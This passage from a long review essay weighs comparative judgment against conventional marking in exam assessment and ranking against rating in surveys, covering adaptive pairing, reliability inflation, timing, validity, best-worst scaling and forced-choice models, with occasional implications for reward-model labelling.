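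Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth having. The information formula gives a pair 1.5 logits apart about 60% of the maximum information. Random pairs average 50% when scores have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic. Aiming for a 1.5-logit gap therefore gives up most of the possible gain over random pairing. At a gap of 2.5 logits, a comparison provides only 28%, less than an average random pair. These calculations use true gaps, but a system that works from rough early scores will often miss its target, so the actual difference from random pairing could be larger or smaller.

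Kimbell prefers to adjust the degree of adaptivity rather than abandon it. In the company's simulations, adaptive pairing could reach the same true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing when judges distinguished the items very well. The simulations assumed a standard deviation of 6.6 logits for expert judges. But the judges in the experiment with 150 essays were all experienced examiners, and the standard deviation from their combined data was only about 1.5 logits. Adaptive pairing would save much less work with a spread that small. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgment platform, stopped exploring its own adaptive system because of concerns about inflated reliability.

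Researchers can also correct the inflated scores afterwards. One of Hamilton and Tawn's corrections adds a small fraction of a win and a loss between every pair of essays, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. It reduced the standard deviation of the adaptive scores to between 1.43 and 1.91 logits, depending on the size of the fraction. The larger fraction worked better on the adaptive data but seemed to shrink the scores from random pairs too much, and researchers won't usually have combined data to help them choose between fractions.

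Hamilton and Tawn therefore prefer a method that simulates the whole assessment, including the choice of pairs, treating the fitted scores as true. They estimate the bias as the average difference between the simulated scores and the fitted ones, and subtract it. This removed nearly all the bias in simulations with 100 items and 20 Swiss rounds. They couldn't try it on the 150 essays because the exact rule for choosing the pairs wasn't available.

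Following a suggestion by Bramley, Verhavert and colleagues changed how scripts are paired. Their system compares each new script only with reference scripts whose scores are already fixed. A script that wins early comparisons by luck is then compared with strong reference scripts, whose scores don't depend on luck in those rounds, so its score should fall. To test this, they removed 20 economics essays from a set of 160 that judges had already compared, and had ten of the original 15 judges place them again among the remaining 140.

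When the reference scores were reliable, ten comparisons per essay produced new scores with a standard deviation only 0.04 to 0.12 logits higher than that of the old ones. When the reference set had an SSR of only 0.50, it was about 1 logit higher. The judges may have remembered some of the essays, and no second group repeated the test. The method also moves part of the work to an earlier stage, because the reference set with the best results had needed 30 comparisons per essay. An exam board could reuse that set for several years if the task stayed similar.

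Other researchers have tried to save work by varying the number of comparisons. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) studied a rule that ends the judging once standard errors fall to a chosen level, with targets from 0.40 down to 0.30 logits. Even with perfectly matched pairs, the formula for the standard error implies at least 25 comparisons per script to reach 0.40 and 45 to reach 0.30. Standard errors also don't show when adaptive pairing has exaggerated the spread of scores.

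## Does comparing beat marking under fair conditions?

Reports that comparative judgment gives better scores than marking are usually based on unequal amounts of work. In a comparison study, each script typically gets ten or more judgments from several people, and a statistical model combines them. In an ordinary exam, one examiner marks each script once, and the candidate receives that mark unadjusted. Better scores in the comparison study could therefore come from the comparing, the extra judgments or the model. Exam boards could add the last two to marking without asking anyone to compare scripts.

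*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites an overview by Steedle and Ferrara of 16 comparison exercises held between 1998 and 2015. The exercises had scale separation reliabilities (SSRs) from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than essay marking usually achieves. But SSR describes scores pooled from many judgments, while the usual figures for marking describe how well one examiner's marks agree with another's. Adaptive pairing can also inflate SSR. For a fairer test, Benton and Gallacher asked how well marks would do with as many judgments per script and the same statistics.

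### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

Benton and Gallacher used the 150 GCSE English essays from the experiment on adaptive pairing. Each was a diary entry or blog post of about 500 words, worth 40 marks. For a separate study, 17 examiners who had not compared the essays had each marked all 150, as had the principal examiner, who leads the marking of the paper.

Nobody knew the essays' true quality, so Benton and Gallacher checked how closely each set of scores ranked the pupils in the same order as their other English results. They had coursework marks for 128 of the pupils and marks in the whole English literature qualification for 121. These marks are imperfect substitutes for true quality, but more accurate essay scores should predict both better.

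They gave marking some of the advantages that comparison studies have. For double marking, they averaged the marks of two randomly chosen examiners. They also scaled the marks by subtracting each examiner's average and dividing by the examiner's standard deviation, which removes differences in how severe examiners are and how widely they spread their marks.

Benton and Gallacher also rebuilt the comparison study out of marks. For example, if the first judge had compared script 131 with script 20, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given those two scripts and recorded a win for the script with the higher mark. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. They repeated this for every comparison in the study, using a different marker in place of each judge, and then fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The rebuilt study had the same pairs, number of judgments and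 model as the real one, but it used no direct comparisons between essays.

| Source of the scores | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons, adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 25.2 | 0.512 | 0.578 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
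| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, scaled | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, scaled | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

The real comparisons predicted coursework very slightly better than the rebuilt ones did, but literature results somewhat less well. With about 125 pupils, a correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so neither difference means much. Benton and Gallacher conclude that placing two essays next to each other has no special benefit. Their data can't rule out a small benefit but show no sign of a large one.

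Random-pair comparisons did clearly better than a single unscaled mark, by a margin similar to one Steedle and Ferrara found in 2016. Scaling the single mark closed a third of the gap for coursework and half for literature. Adding a second scaled mark closed the rest. The adaptive comparisons took 25 minutes per essay and predicted coursework no better than one scaled mark, which took 7 minutes.

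If examiners made errors of the same size in both formats, one would expect 13 comparisons to be roughly as informative as two marks, which is about what was found. A comparison records only a win or a loss. By the earlier noise calculation, 13.4 comparisons per essay carry as much information as about four marks if all the essays are nearly equal in quality. Random pairing loses around half of that when the essays vary as much as Bramley considered realistic for exam scripts. The rebuilt study shows the loss directly. It used marks from 13.4 examiners per essay and reached a correlation of 0.562 with coursework, while a plain average of all 17 examiners' marks reached 0.660.

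Only the examiners who compared essays had marked this exam paper before. If that experience helps, it gave the comparisons an unfair advantage, and equally experienced examiners might have done better by marking. However, the markers had a detailed mark scheme and spent about four times as long on an essay each time they judged it. The experiment therefore shows only that quick comparisons by experienced examiners were about as accurate as slow marking by less experienced ones.

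Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, tested the role of the statistical model by reanalysing published comparison studies using raw scores instead of modelled ones. The raw scores were less reliable and valid in about a fifth of cases, so the model often seems to matter little once the comparisons have been made. This doesn't show that comparing is more accurate than marking, because a judge's severity cancels out of a raw comparison but still affects a raw mark, and Jones's raw scores still drew on many judgments per script.

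### Ranking sixty history answers

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, ran a test that equalised the number of judgments more simply. In *Rank ordering versus marking*, Holmes, Black and Morin took one source-based question from each of three exam boards' AS history papers, and 60 answers to each question. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners each ranked all 60 answers from best to worst. In a parallel exercise, smaller teams had marked the papers in the usual way.

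To make 60 answers easier to sort, each principal examiner chose six or seven "anchor" answers of varying quality. The examiners discussed the anchors at a day-long training meeting. They then placed each new answer between two anchors and refined its position by comparing it with its neighbours. Instead of a mark scheme, they used a diagram of the qualities that make a good historical answer.

Holmes and colleagues could then compare one examiner's ranking with one examiner's marks, without fitting a statistical model to either. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which ignores how harshly an examiner marks. The test therefore bears on the psychological claim that people make smaller errors when they compare, not just on whether comparing cancels out differences in severity.

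Averaged over the three questions, the correlation with the principal examiner's order was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking. The average correlation between pairs of examiners was 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The imbalance in experience here was the opposite of that in Benton and Gallacher's study. Most of the rankers had never marked the paper in question, and all of them were new to the diagram. Agreement with the principal examiner was 0.66 for the eight who had marked the paper before and 0.58 for the 31 newcomers. That difference could easily be due to chance, but ranking might do slightly better among experienced examiners. Because the two studies have opposite biases and neither found a clear advantage for comparing, a large advantage is unlikely, at least for trained examiners with time to read.

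In another experiment, training examiners by having them rank essays worked less well overall than traditional training. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) started from Laming's claim that people compare better than they judge absolutely, and tested whether practising by ranking essays would help examiners mark more consistently. Ten examiners trained in both ways and marked 50 history essays after each. Their marks were significantly closer to the principal examiner's after the traditional training, although ranking gave slightly better results at the very top and bottom of the mark range. The examiners still had to turn their rankings into marks, so the experiment doesn't test comparison as a replacement for marking. It does show that even if people are good at comparing, that doesn't automatically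 make them better at scoring.

### Time per judgment and time per score

Comparing may still be quicker than marking, even if it isn't much more accurate. In Benton and Gallacher's study, the software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per comparison, or 1.75 minutes for each essay in the pair. They estimated that marking one essay took 7 minutes. By that count, comparing produced judgments four times as fast as marking, and this speed was the advantage that remained after their analysis.

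But a single comparison does not give an essay a score. With 13.4 comparisons, each essay took 23.5 minutes of examiners' time, about as much as triple marking, and the result was only as good as double marking. The estimate of 7 minutes to mark an essay is rough, since it comes from a questionnaire that asked how long examiners took to mark this essay together with a shorter question. Benton and Gallacher put the average for both at around 11 minutes. They meant to divide this in proportion to the marks available, which would give the essay 8 minutes, not 7. Double marking would then take 16 minutes, still less than comparing.

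Holmes and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about comparison. Their examiners also judged the history answers in random pairs, taking about 5 minutes per pair. The researchers discarded comparisons at random to see how few they needed to predict candidates' marks on the other history paper. For the question they examined most closely, 4.2 comparisons per answer predicted those marks as well as one examiner's marks did, and 5 did as well as two examiners'. Because each comparison covers two answers, this works out at 10.5 and 12.5 minutes per answer. They estimated that double marking could take up to 30 minutes.

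Nobody had timed the marking, so this saving depends on Holmes and colleagues' assumption that it took about as long as ranking, which the examiners had put at roughly 15 minutes per answer. If marking a history answer took only 7 minutes, like the English essays, double marking would take 14 minutes and the saving would almost disappear. Using so few comparisons is also risky. With around 130 to 155 comparisons in total, the Bradley-Terry model could barely be fitted, and its reliability estimates became erratic. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an exam board would need a safety margin. Doubling the number to 10 comparisons per answer would take 25 minutes.

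Comparison looks worse when answers are short. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) cite an experiment by McMahon and Jones in which five science teachers assessed 154 short responses. Comparing took 14 hours, almost five times as long as marking, which took 3. Double marking would have taken about 6. According to Kelly and colleagues, each comparison took 33 seconds, while marking one script took 51. Since each comparison covers two scripts, the teachers judged scripts about three times as fast when they compared. But at 33 seconds each, 14 hours is enough for some 1,500 comparisons, and comparing took longer overall because each script was judged about 20 times.

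The teachers may have needed fewer comparisons than they made, since their SSR was already 0.87. The accuracy of the marks from those 3 hours is also unclear, so the experiment doesn't show how long each method takes to produce equally good scores. Benton and Gallacher's comparison is more useful because they measured how good the scores were for the time spent.

Comparing essays may be faster than marking them simply because the examiner doesn't have to consult a mark scheme or decide between 27 and 28 marks. Benton and Gallacher suggest asking examiners for an intuitive score from 1 to 10 and scaling the results. They didn't test this, but if quick scores proved nearly as accurate as careful ones, quick scoring might cost less than either comparing or careful marking. The comparison with quick scoring matters most for reward models, because a labeller who rates a chatbot's answer from 1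 to 7 is already giving a quick score. A company therefore can't assume that comparing will save a labeller as much time as it saves an examiner.

Some reported judging speeds are so high that the judges may not have read the scripts. Benton and Gallacher's judges got through about 300 words a minute, a normal reading speed. A blog post by No More Marking, the company behind the software, had reported an average of 23 seconds for comparisons of GCSE English essays. For essays as long as Benton and Gallacher's, that would mean reading almost 3,000 words a minute. Benton and Gallacher acknowledge that the essays may have been much shorter, or that judges may have remembered essays they had seen before, but otherwise the judges must have decided at a glance.

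### What the judges reward

Predicting other exam results is one kind of evidence for validity, but some advocates have argued that comparative judgments need little other evidence. Kelly and colleagues quote Pollitt, who argued in 2009 that no method could be more valid than deciding directly which work is more creative or effective. Pollitt suggested that agreement among many judges is the best evidence of validity one could want. On this view, a mark scheme only makes it harder for experts to judge quality directly.

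Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and find it incomplete. If scores are valid because experts agree, researchers need to say who counts as an expert, and they rarely do. They also sometimes discard "misfitting" judges, whose choices differ from the group's. If those judges are experts, excluding them undermines the claim that the scores represent experts' collective view.

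Members of a group can also agree with each other while valuing different qualities from another group. In another part of McMahon and Jones's work, pupils and teachers both compared accounts of a chemistry experiment. The pupils gave priority to recalling facts, and the teachers to scientific explanation. Reliability was 0.89 for the pupils and 0.87 for the teachers, so nobody could have detected this difference from those figures. Here the teachers' view should obviously prevail, but the choice would be less obvious if two groups of teachers disagreed, or two groups of people rating a chatbot.

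Kelly and colleagues also think that advocates have relied too heavily on psychology. Researchers often quote Laming's statement that all judgments are comparisons, but seldom add his view that these judgments are "little better than ordinal". Laming concluded that exams should use only questions that examiners can mark objectively. A judge who compares two long scripts also has to remember the first while reading the second. Bramley had already warned that the judge might instead measure each script against a standard in her head, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

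Two of the researchers they criticised, Jones and Inglis, replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023). They agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for changing exams, but deny ever relying on it. They point to a series of studies that tested validity directly. Comparison scores generally rose with marks, test results or teachers' estimates for the same pupils. In secondary school mathematics, scores for written explanations depended on pupils' numeracy and not on their writing skills. In primary school they depended on both, so judges may have rewarded good writing as well as good mathematics. When people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 judged undergraduate work, their scores were unreliable and agreed only modestly with experts' scores.

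These studies answer the criticism that researchers took validity for granted. They don't show that comparing is more valid than marking, because we can't tell from a correlation with marks which method is closer to the truth when the two differ.

Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, offers more direct evidence for the psychological claim. He cites a study that he and Wheadon published in 2015, in which secondary school pupils assessed one another's work. The average correlation between raters was −0.02 when the pupils judged work absolutely, and the average reliability was 0.86 when they compared. These figures measure different things, because comparison scores pool many judgments. But pooling can't explain the whole difference, since averaging more marks helps only if the marks agree at least a little, and these didn't. The study suggests that comparing may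 help untrained judges much more than it helps examiners, who have years of practice at scoring. Labellers may be closer to the pupils, depending on how much training they get.

Jones accepts the objection about misfitting judges and thinks researchers should rarely remove them. He also notes that advocates, himself included, have written most of the literature on comparative judgment.

In their own study, Egelandsdal and Færstad examined what judges reward when the scripts are long. They used 107 conventionally graded exam papers from two third-year law courses at a Norwegian university. Nine examiners then made 90 comparisons each, with adaptive pairing. SSR was 0.89 for International Climate Law and 0.85 for Tax Law, though the adaptive pairing may have inflated both figures.

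Course coordinators, who didn't see the original grades, divided the new rankings into grades. More than 90% of papers in each course got the same grade as before or the one next to it, but fewer than half got exactly the same grade. Setting the boundaries took the Tax Law coordinator nearly ten hours, because they had to reread papers on either side of each possible boundary. Any comparison of the total time each method takes should include this work.

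Six papers moved by two grades or more. In each course, the coordinator and an independent expert regraded these papers without looking at either earlier grade. One Tax Law paper had risen from a C to an A. The reviewers found its structure very clear but its legal reasoning superficial, and gave it a strong D and a weak C. Two Climate Law papers that had risen to an A were also well organised but thin on analysis. The reviewers gave about a B to one of the papers that had fallen, which had gone from an A to a C, and noted relevant legal reasoning in a dense and indirect style.

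The expert then looked for patterns among the papers that had changed grade. Of the 26 that did better under comparison, 13 were fluent and readable and only 4 were not. Of the 25 that did worse, 17 lacked fluency and none was notably fluent. The pattern for structure was similar. Several examiners admitted that presentation had influenced them more than they intended, and some said they had read papers only in part.

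This warning about comparison is weaker than it first appears. The reviewers regraded papers in the conventional way, and one of the two in each course had overseen the original grading, so they were likely to side with the original grades. Those grades mostly came from a single examiner and also contained errors. The expert didn't assess fluency in papers whose grades hadn't changed, so there was no baseline.

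Haste may have contributed to the discrepancies with the original grades, but the study doesn't show that slower judging would solve the problem. Two of the Climate Law examiners typically spent 18 to 24 seconds on a comparison, when reading a pair of the shortest papers in full would have taken about 7 minutes at a normal pace. They saw each paper about three times on average, so they could sometimes rely on memory, but they couldn't have read the papers properly at that speed. They also knew that their choices wouldn't affect any student's grade. The Tax Law examiners had to give a written reason for each choice and typically took between 2 and 22 minutes. Yet their results agreed less well with the original grades, and four of the six largest discrepancies came from their course. This may be because the Tax Law papers were longer.

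Benton and Gallacher had looked for a similar bias and not found it. If judges were using length as a shortcut, comparison scores should have depended more on word count than marks did, but the relationship was much the same for both. Comparison scores also correlated at 0.80 with the average of the 17 marks, close to the 0.85 expected if both measured the same quality and only the comparison scores contained random error. Their judges were experienced markers who took the time to read the 500-word essays. Comparison evidently doesn't have to reward appearances, but a judge who can finish a task by clicking on the more polished of two long texts may be tempted to do so.

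### Linking two different exams

Comparison has a clearer advantage in matching standards between different years' exams, which is hard to do by marking. A new exam is rarely exactly as hard as last year's, so 30 marks this year may represent better or worse work than 30 marks last year. If the two exams share some questions or candidates, statisticians can work out which marks are equivalent. Often they share neither, partly because reused questions are hard to keep secret. Marking more carefully doesn't help, because examiners mark each exam against its own mark scheme.

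Judges can instead compare scripts from the two exams, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. If scripts with 33 marks on the new exam win half of their comparisons against scripts with 30 marks on the old one, the board can treat those marks as equivalent and move its grade boundaries to match. The older version of this method compares each of a small number of scripts many times to build a common scale. A newer version uses each script only once and estimates the difference between the exams directly from the marks of the winners and losers, so it can include many more scripts for the same amount of judging.

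Judges might not allow correctly for differences in exam difficulty. Good and Cresswell (1988) found that examiners tended to give candidates lower grades than statistically predicted on harder papers, and higher grades than predicted on easier ones. But those examiners were awarding grades, not comparing scripts, and the predictions may have been wrong. To settle this, researchers needed two exams whose relative difficulty they already knew.

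*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), a study from Ofqual, used such exams. England's National Reference Test tracks standards in English and mathematics with eight booklets in each subject. Every question appears in two booklets, so statisticians can estimate each booklet's difficulty precisely. The researchers chose pairs of booklets with no questions in common, like exams from two different years, and asked 24 examiners in each subject to judge scripts from them. Across 17 exercises with different versions of the method, the judges' results were mostly close to the statistical estimates.

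This is better evidence than most research on comparison and marking provides, because the results could be checked against a trustworthy answer. But the booklets in each pair were almost equally hard. The mathematics booklets differed by at most about 2 marks out of 50, and the English writing tasks didn't differ at all, so even a judge who made no allowance for difficulty would have had little chance to go wrong. Earlier studies gave mixed results, including a poor match for science exams, although those exams covered largely different content and the statistical benchmark may have been wrong.

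Exam boards have begun to use comparison to check grade boundaries. The usual practice has been for senior examiners to read scripts near a suggested boundary and say whether they deserve the grade, according to *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient*. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* reports that the board used comparisons to confirm that grade boundaries in two sessions of GCSE English Language were at similar standards. AQA considers the method impractical for large-scale marking because of the time and resources it needs. Checking a boundary takes far less work because judges only need a sample of scripts.

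## Ranking versus rating in surveys

Exam boards want to measure scripts, so they treat an examiner's rating habits as a nuisance. Survey researchers often want to measure the person who answers, such as how much a parent values obedience or how anxious a job applicant is, which makes rating habits harder to remove. A board can spot a lenient examiner by having colleagues mark the same scripts, but nobody else can report a parent's own values. If she rates every value as very important, she may hold them all strongly or she may tend to give high ratings.

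### How people misuse rating scales

Some people give every item the same high rating. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, explain this with Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for a satisfactory solution instead of looking for the best one. Someone who has to rate 13 good qualities can save effort by calling them all "extremely important". Krosnick and Alwin expected this to happen most with hard questions, long interviews and respondents with little education.

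Some people agree with any statement on a questionnaire, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. A parent with this habit may agree both that children should obey without question and that children should question their parents.

People also use scales differently, as exam markers do. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner note in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (2020) that these habits vary between cultures. If people in one country say "strongly agree" more readily than people in another, their average answers can differ even when their opinions don't.

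Any of these habits can create correlations between unrelated answers. If some people give high numbers throughout and others give low ones, a high answer to one question will tend to go with a high answer to the next, whatever the questions are about. Careless answers can have the same effect. Krosnick and Alwin describe a survey that asked whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations wanted peace with Israel. Answers to the two questions were strongly related. The relation disappeared when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion and the analysis left out those who said no.

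Ranking prevents these habits. A person can't put 13 qualities in first place, and she can't agree with two statements when she has to pick one. Without a numbered scale, she can't favour its middle or its ends. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares therefore write that forced choice, in which people pick between statements or rank a few of them, eliminates biases that affect all items alike (*Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, 2011). But ranking doesn't make people think harder. A respondent in a hurry can still pick the first item on the list, and Krosnick and Alwin warn that people satisfice in rankings too, though with less serious consequences.

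### What parents want in children

The 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included an experiment on the two formats. Interviewers showed people 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. A random third of respondents rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The rest picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The researchers gave 5 points to the top quality, 4 to the next two, 3 to the seven in the middle, 2 to the next two and 1 to the bottom one, so the scores of each person in this group added up to 39.

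Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that ranking and rating put the qualities in a similar average order but implied different patterns of values within people. An earlier version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, covers the 655 parents who ranked the qualities and the 318 who rated them. The two average orders correlated at 0.97, with honesty first in both and acting as a boy or girl should last.

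This suggests that the format hardly matters for finding out which items people prefer on average, which is close to what a reward model has to learn. But these qualities differed a lot in popularity. Among the parents who ranked, 66% included honesty in their top three, and only 3% included acting as a boy or girl should. Two answers from the same chatbot may be much closer in quality.

Rankings and ratings gave different results about which values go together. Earlier research with rankings had placed parents on a line from valuing conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) to valuing self-direction (curiosity, judgment, responsibility). The 1980 rankings showed the same opposition. In the ratings, however, all 13 qualities correlated positively, and parents who valued self-direction also tended to value conformity (a correlation of 0.68).

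Neither result is straightforward evidence about parents. People who rate everything highly raise the correlations between ratings, while the fixed total of 39 lowers the correlations between rankings. Even if parents ranked the 13 qualities at random, the totals for any two separate groups of four would have a correlation of −0.44, because points given to one group aren't available for the other.

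Krosnick and Alwin tried to find out which format was misleading by excluding respondents who made few distinctions between the qualities. Of the 468 respondents who rated the qualities, 9.8% gave all 13 the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. People with less education made fewer distinctions. Parents made no more distinctions than people without children, although the subject presumably mattered more to parents.

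This analysis adjusted for a general tendency to give high ratings, and that adjustment alone lowered the correlation between self-direction and conformity to −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed more of the people who made few distinctions, the correlation moved towards the pattern in the rankings.

| People removed | Correlation between self-direction and conformity |
|---|---|
| None | −0.12 |
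| Same rating for all 13 qualities | −0.12 |
| Same rating for at least 11 | −0.27 |
| Same rating for at least 9 | −0.43 |
| Same rating for at least 8 | −0.47 |

In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) take this result to suggest that ranking may be the better way to measure values. But removing the people who made no distinctions, who are the most likely to have been careless, did not change the correlation. It changed only when the researchers also removed people who had made some distinctions, many of whom may have been sincere.

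Removing people this way can also create a negative correlation. Suppose everyone answers carefully and the true correlation is −0.12. If a researcher drops the 42% of people with the smallest gap between their ratings of the two values, the correlation among the rest will be about −0.36, because only people with a clear preference for one value remain. Krosnick and Alwin selected people by the number of equal ratings, not by this gap, so the effect on their data was probably smaller. They also found that the spread of ratings for each value stayed the same as the sample shrank, but in this example it would grow. Still, some of the change from −0.12 to −0.47 may come from the selection.

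Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in their position between self-direction and conformity when it was measured by rankings, and 27% when it was measured by ratings. This is better evidence for ranking, although sociologists had developed the theory behind these predictions mostly from rankings, which may have given that format an advantage.

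Other studies of values don't consistently favour ranking. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites earlier work in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other measures. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported evidence that ratings were more valid. Ranking also takes about three times as long as rating, according to one 1979 estimate.

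### The best and worst of four

Ranking a long list is tiring, and comparing every pair takes even more work. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, people see a few items at a time, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains why this is efficient. If A is the best of A, B, C and D, and D is the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C beat D. One answer settles five of the six pairs, all but B against C. An item's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst.

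*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers judged how positive or negative each one was. In the rating version, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst version, workers picked the most positive and the most negative of four terms. Both versions collected the same total number of answers.

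When the researchers showed a worker the same term again, minutes or days later, the worker changed the rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each set of answers in half, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores.

| Terms | Best-worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
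| Phrases with a negating word | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many answers to reach the 0.95 that ratings achieved. But each best-worst question requires reading four terms instead of one. By the time best-worst scaling reached 0.95, each term had appeared in 12 questions, compared with 10 ratings, so the method saved no reading. This hardly matters for single words, but it would for long chatbot responses. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to measure the effort each kind of question took.

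The extra readings in best-worst scaling don't fully explain its higher reliability for phrases like "nothing wrong". In the full data, each term appeared 40 times in each half for best-worst scaling but received only 10 ratings per half. The standard formula for lengthening a test implies that four times as many ratings would raise the reliability for all terms from 0.95 to 0.99, slightly above the best-worst figure. For positive phrases with a negating word, reliability would rise from 0.17 to only about 0.45, well below the 0.79 for best-worst scaling. Comparing seems to help people place these phrases, although there were only 83 of them.

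The researchers also averaged the raw ratings. Correcting for workers who rated high or low, as Benton and Gallacher did for examiners, might have made the ratings more reliable.

Comparison may also improve judgments of people. In *Is It All Relative?*, a 2011 review of research on subjects such as employees' performance, attitudes and personality, Goffin and Olson found that comparative ratings were more valid than absolute ones in studies that compared the two. This finding supports the psychological claim about comparison more directly than reliability figures do.

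A comparative rating in this sense can still be a number, such as the percentage of colleagues an employee outperforms. Goffin and Olson's review therefore supports telling judges what to compare with, but doesn't show that they should record only a winner. The choice of comparison group also matters. In five experiments, *How are personality judgments made* found that people's ratings of the same person's personality depended on how that person's behaviour ranked within a group. The effect was the same whether they answered on a seven-point scale or chose between two categories.

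### When everyone gets the same total

Ranking fixes the total, which stops people from giving everything a high score but also hides real differences between people. Suppose a personality test measures how calm, careful and sociable someone is, and each trait has a true level from 0 to 10. The test asks people to rank the three traits from most to least like them, and gives 3 points to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third, so everyone's total is 6 whatever their true levels.

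| | Calm | Careful | Sociable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's true levels | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Sam's true levels | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Ruth's ranking scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Sam's ranking scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

If Ruth is far above Sam on every trait but both rank their traits in the same order, a ranking survey gives them identical scores. Everyone's scores add up to the same total, so no one can score above average on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. An employer can't use them to choose between Ruth and Sam. Pairwise scales have no zero point because of the same limitation.

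Employers nevertheless like forced-choice tests because applicants find them harder to fake. An applicant can rate herself highly on every trait, but if she has to choose between two equally attractive statements, she can't tell which answer will impress the employer.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares proposed a statistical repair based on Thurstone's law. They assume that each statement has some appeal to a person, which depends on one of her traits and on chance, and that she picks the statement with the greater appeal. If statement i measures trait a and statement k measures trait b, the probability that she picks i is

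P(i over k) = Φ([λ(i)η(a) − λ(k)η(b) − γ] / √[ψ(i)² + ψ(k)²])

Here η is the person's level of a trait, in standard deviations from the average, and λ is how strongly a statement reflects its trait. The constant γ allows for one statement being more popular than the other, and each ψ is the standard deviation of the random part of a statement's appeal.

Suppose Ruth is one standard deviation above average in both calmness and carefulness, and Sam is one below in both. Each has to choose between "I manage to relax easily" and "I keep my paperwork in order". If λ is 0.8 for both statements and γ is zero, the top of the fraction is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for Ruth and −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 for Sam. Each has a 50% chance of picking either statement, so we can't tell them apart by their choices.

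If the second statement is instead "I struggle to organize my paperwork", which describes careless people and has a λ of −0.8, the top of the fraction becomes 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for Ruth and −1.6 for Sam. If each ψ is 0.6, Ruth has a 97% chance of choosing the statement that she relaxes easily, and Sam has a 3% chance. Pairs of favourable statements measure the difference between two traits, while pairs that mix favourable and unfavourable statements measure their sum. With both kinds of pair, the model can estimate the level of each trait.

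Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tested this on simulated answers to a questionnaire with two traits and 12 statements for each. When the questionnaire included both kinds of pair, the estimated scores correlated at about 0.87 with the true ones. When every statement was favourable, the correlation was about 0.6 for unrelated traits and 0.35 for traits that tended to go together.

Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements brings back the problem that forced choice was meant to solve, because an applicant can easily see that "I manage to relax easily" will please an employer more than "I struggle to organize my paperwork". Schulte and colleagues therefore tested whether the model could work with favourable statements alone if the questionnaire measured more traits. Even with 30 traits, the scores remained partly ipsative. When λ was set to realistic values, below the 0.65 to 0.95 used in the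 original simulations, reliability stayed below 0.80, which they consider too low for decisions about individuals.

Results from real questionnaires are mixed. Schulte and colleagues describe one study in which scores from the new model didn't predict job performance at all, while the old ipsative scores from the same answers correlated with it at 0.38. In a study of feedback from colleagues, forced-choice scores from the new model were more valid than ordinary ratings, but ratings with a statistical correction for bias were equally valid. Most of the other comparisons involved people with little reason to fake their answers, so they didn't test the main advantage of forced choice. Companies that sell tests wrote a substantial part of this literature.

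Apart from the missing zero point, this problem matters less for reward models, because developers want to compare answers rather than labellers. They don't need a labeller's choices to show whether she likes chatbots more than her colleagues do.

### When the format reverses the answer

Ranking and rating differ in reliability and in what they leave out, and they can also lead people to prefer different things. Collecting more responses would reduce random error, but it wouldn't remove this disagreement.

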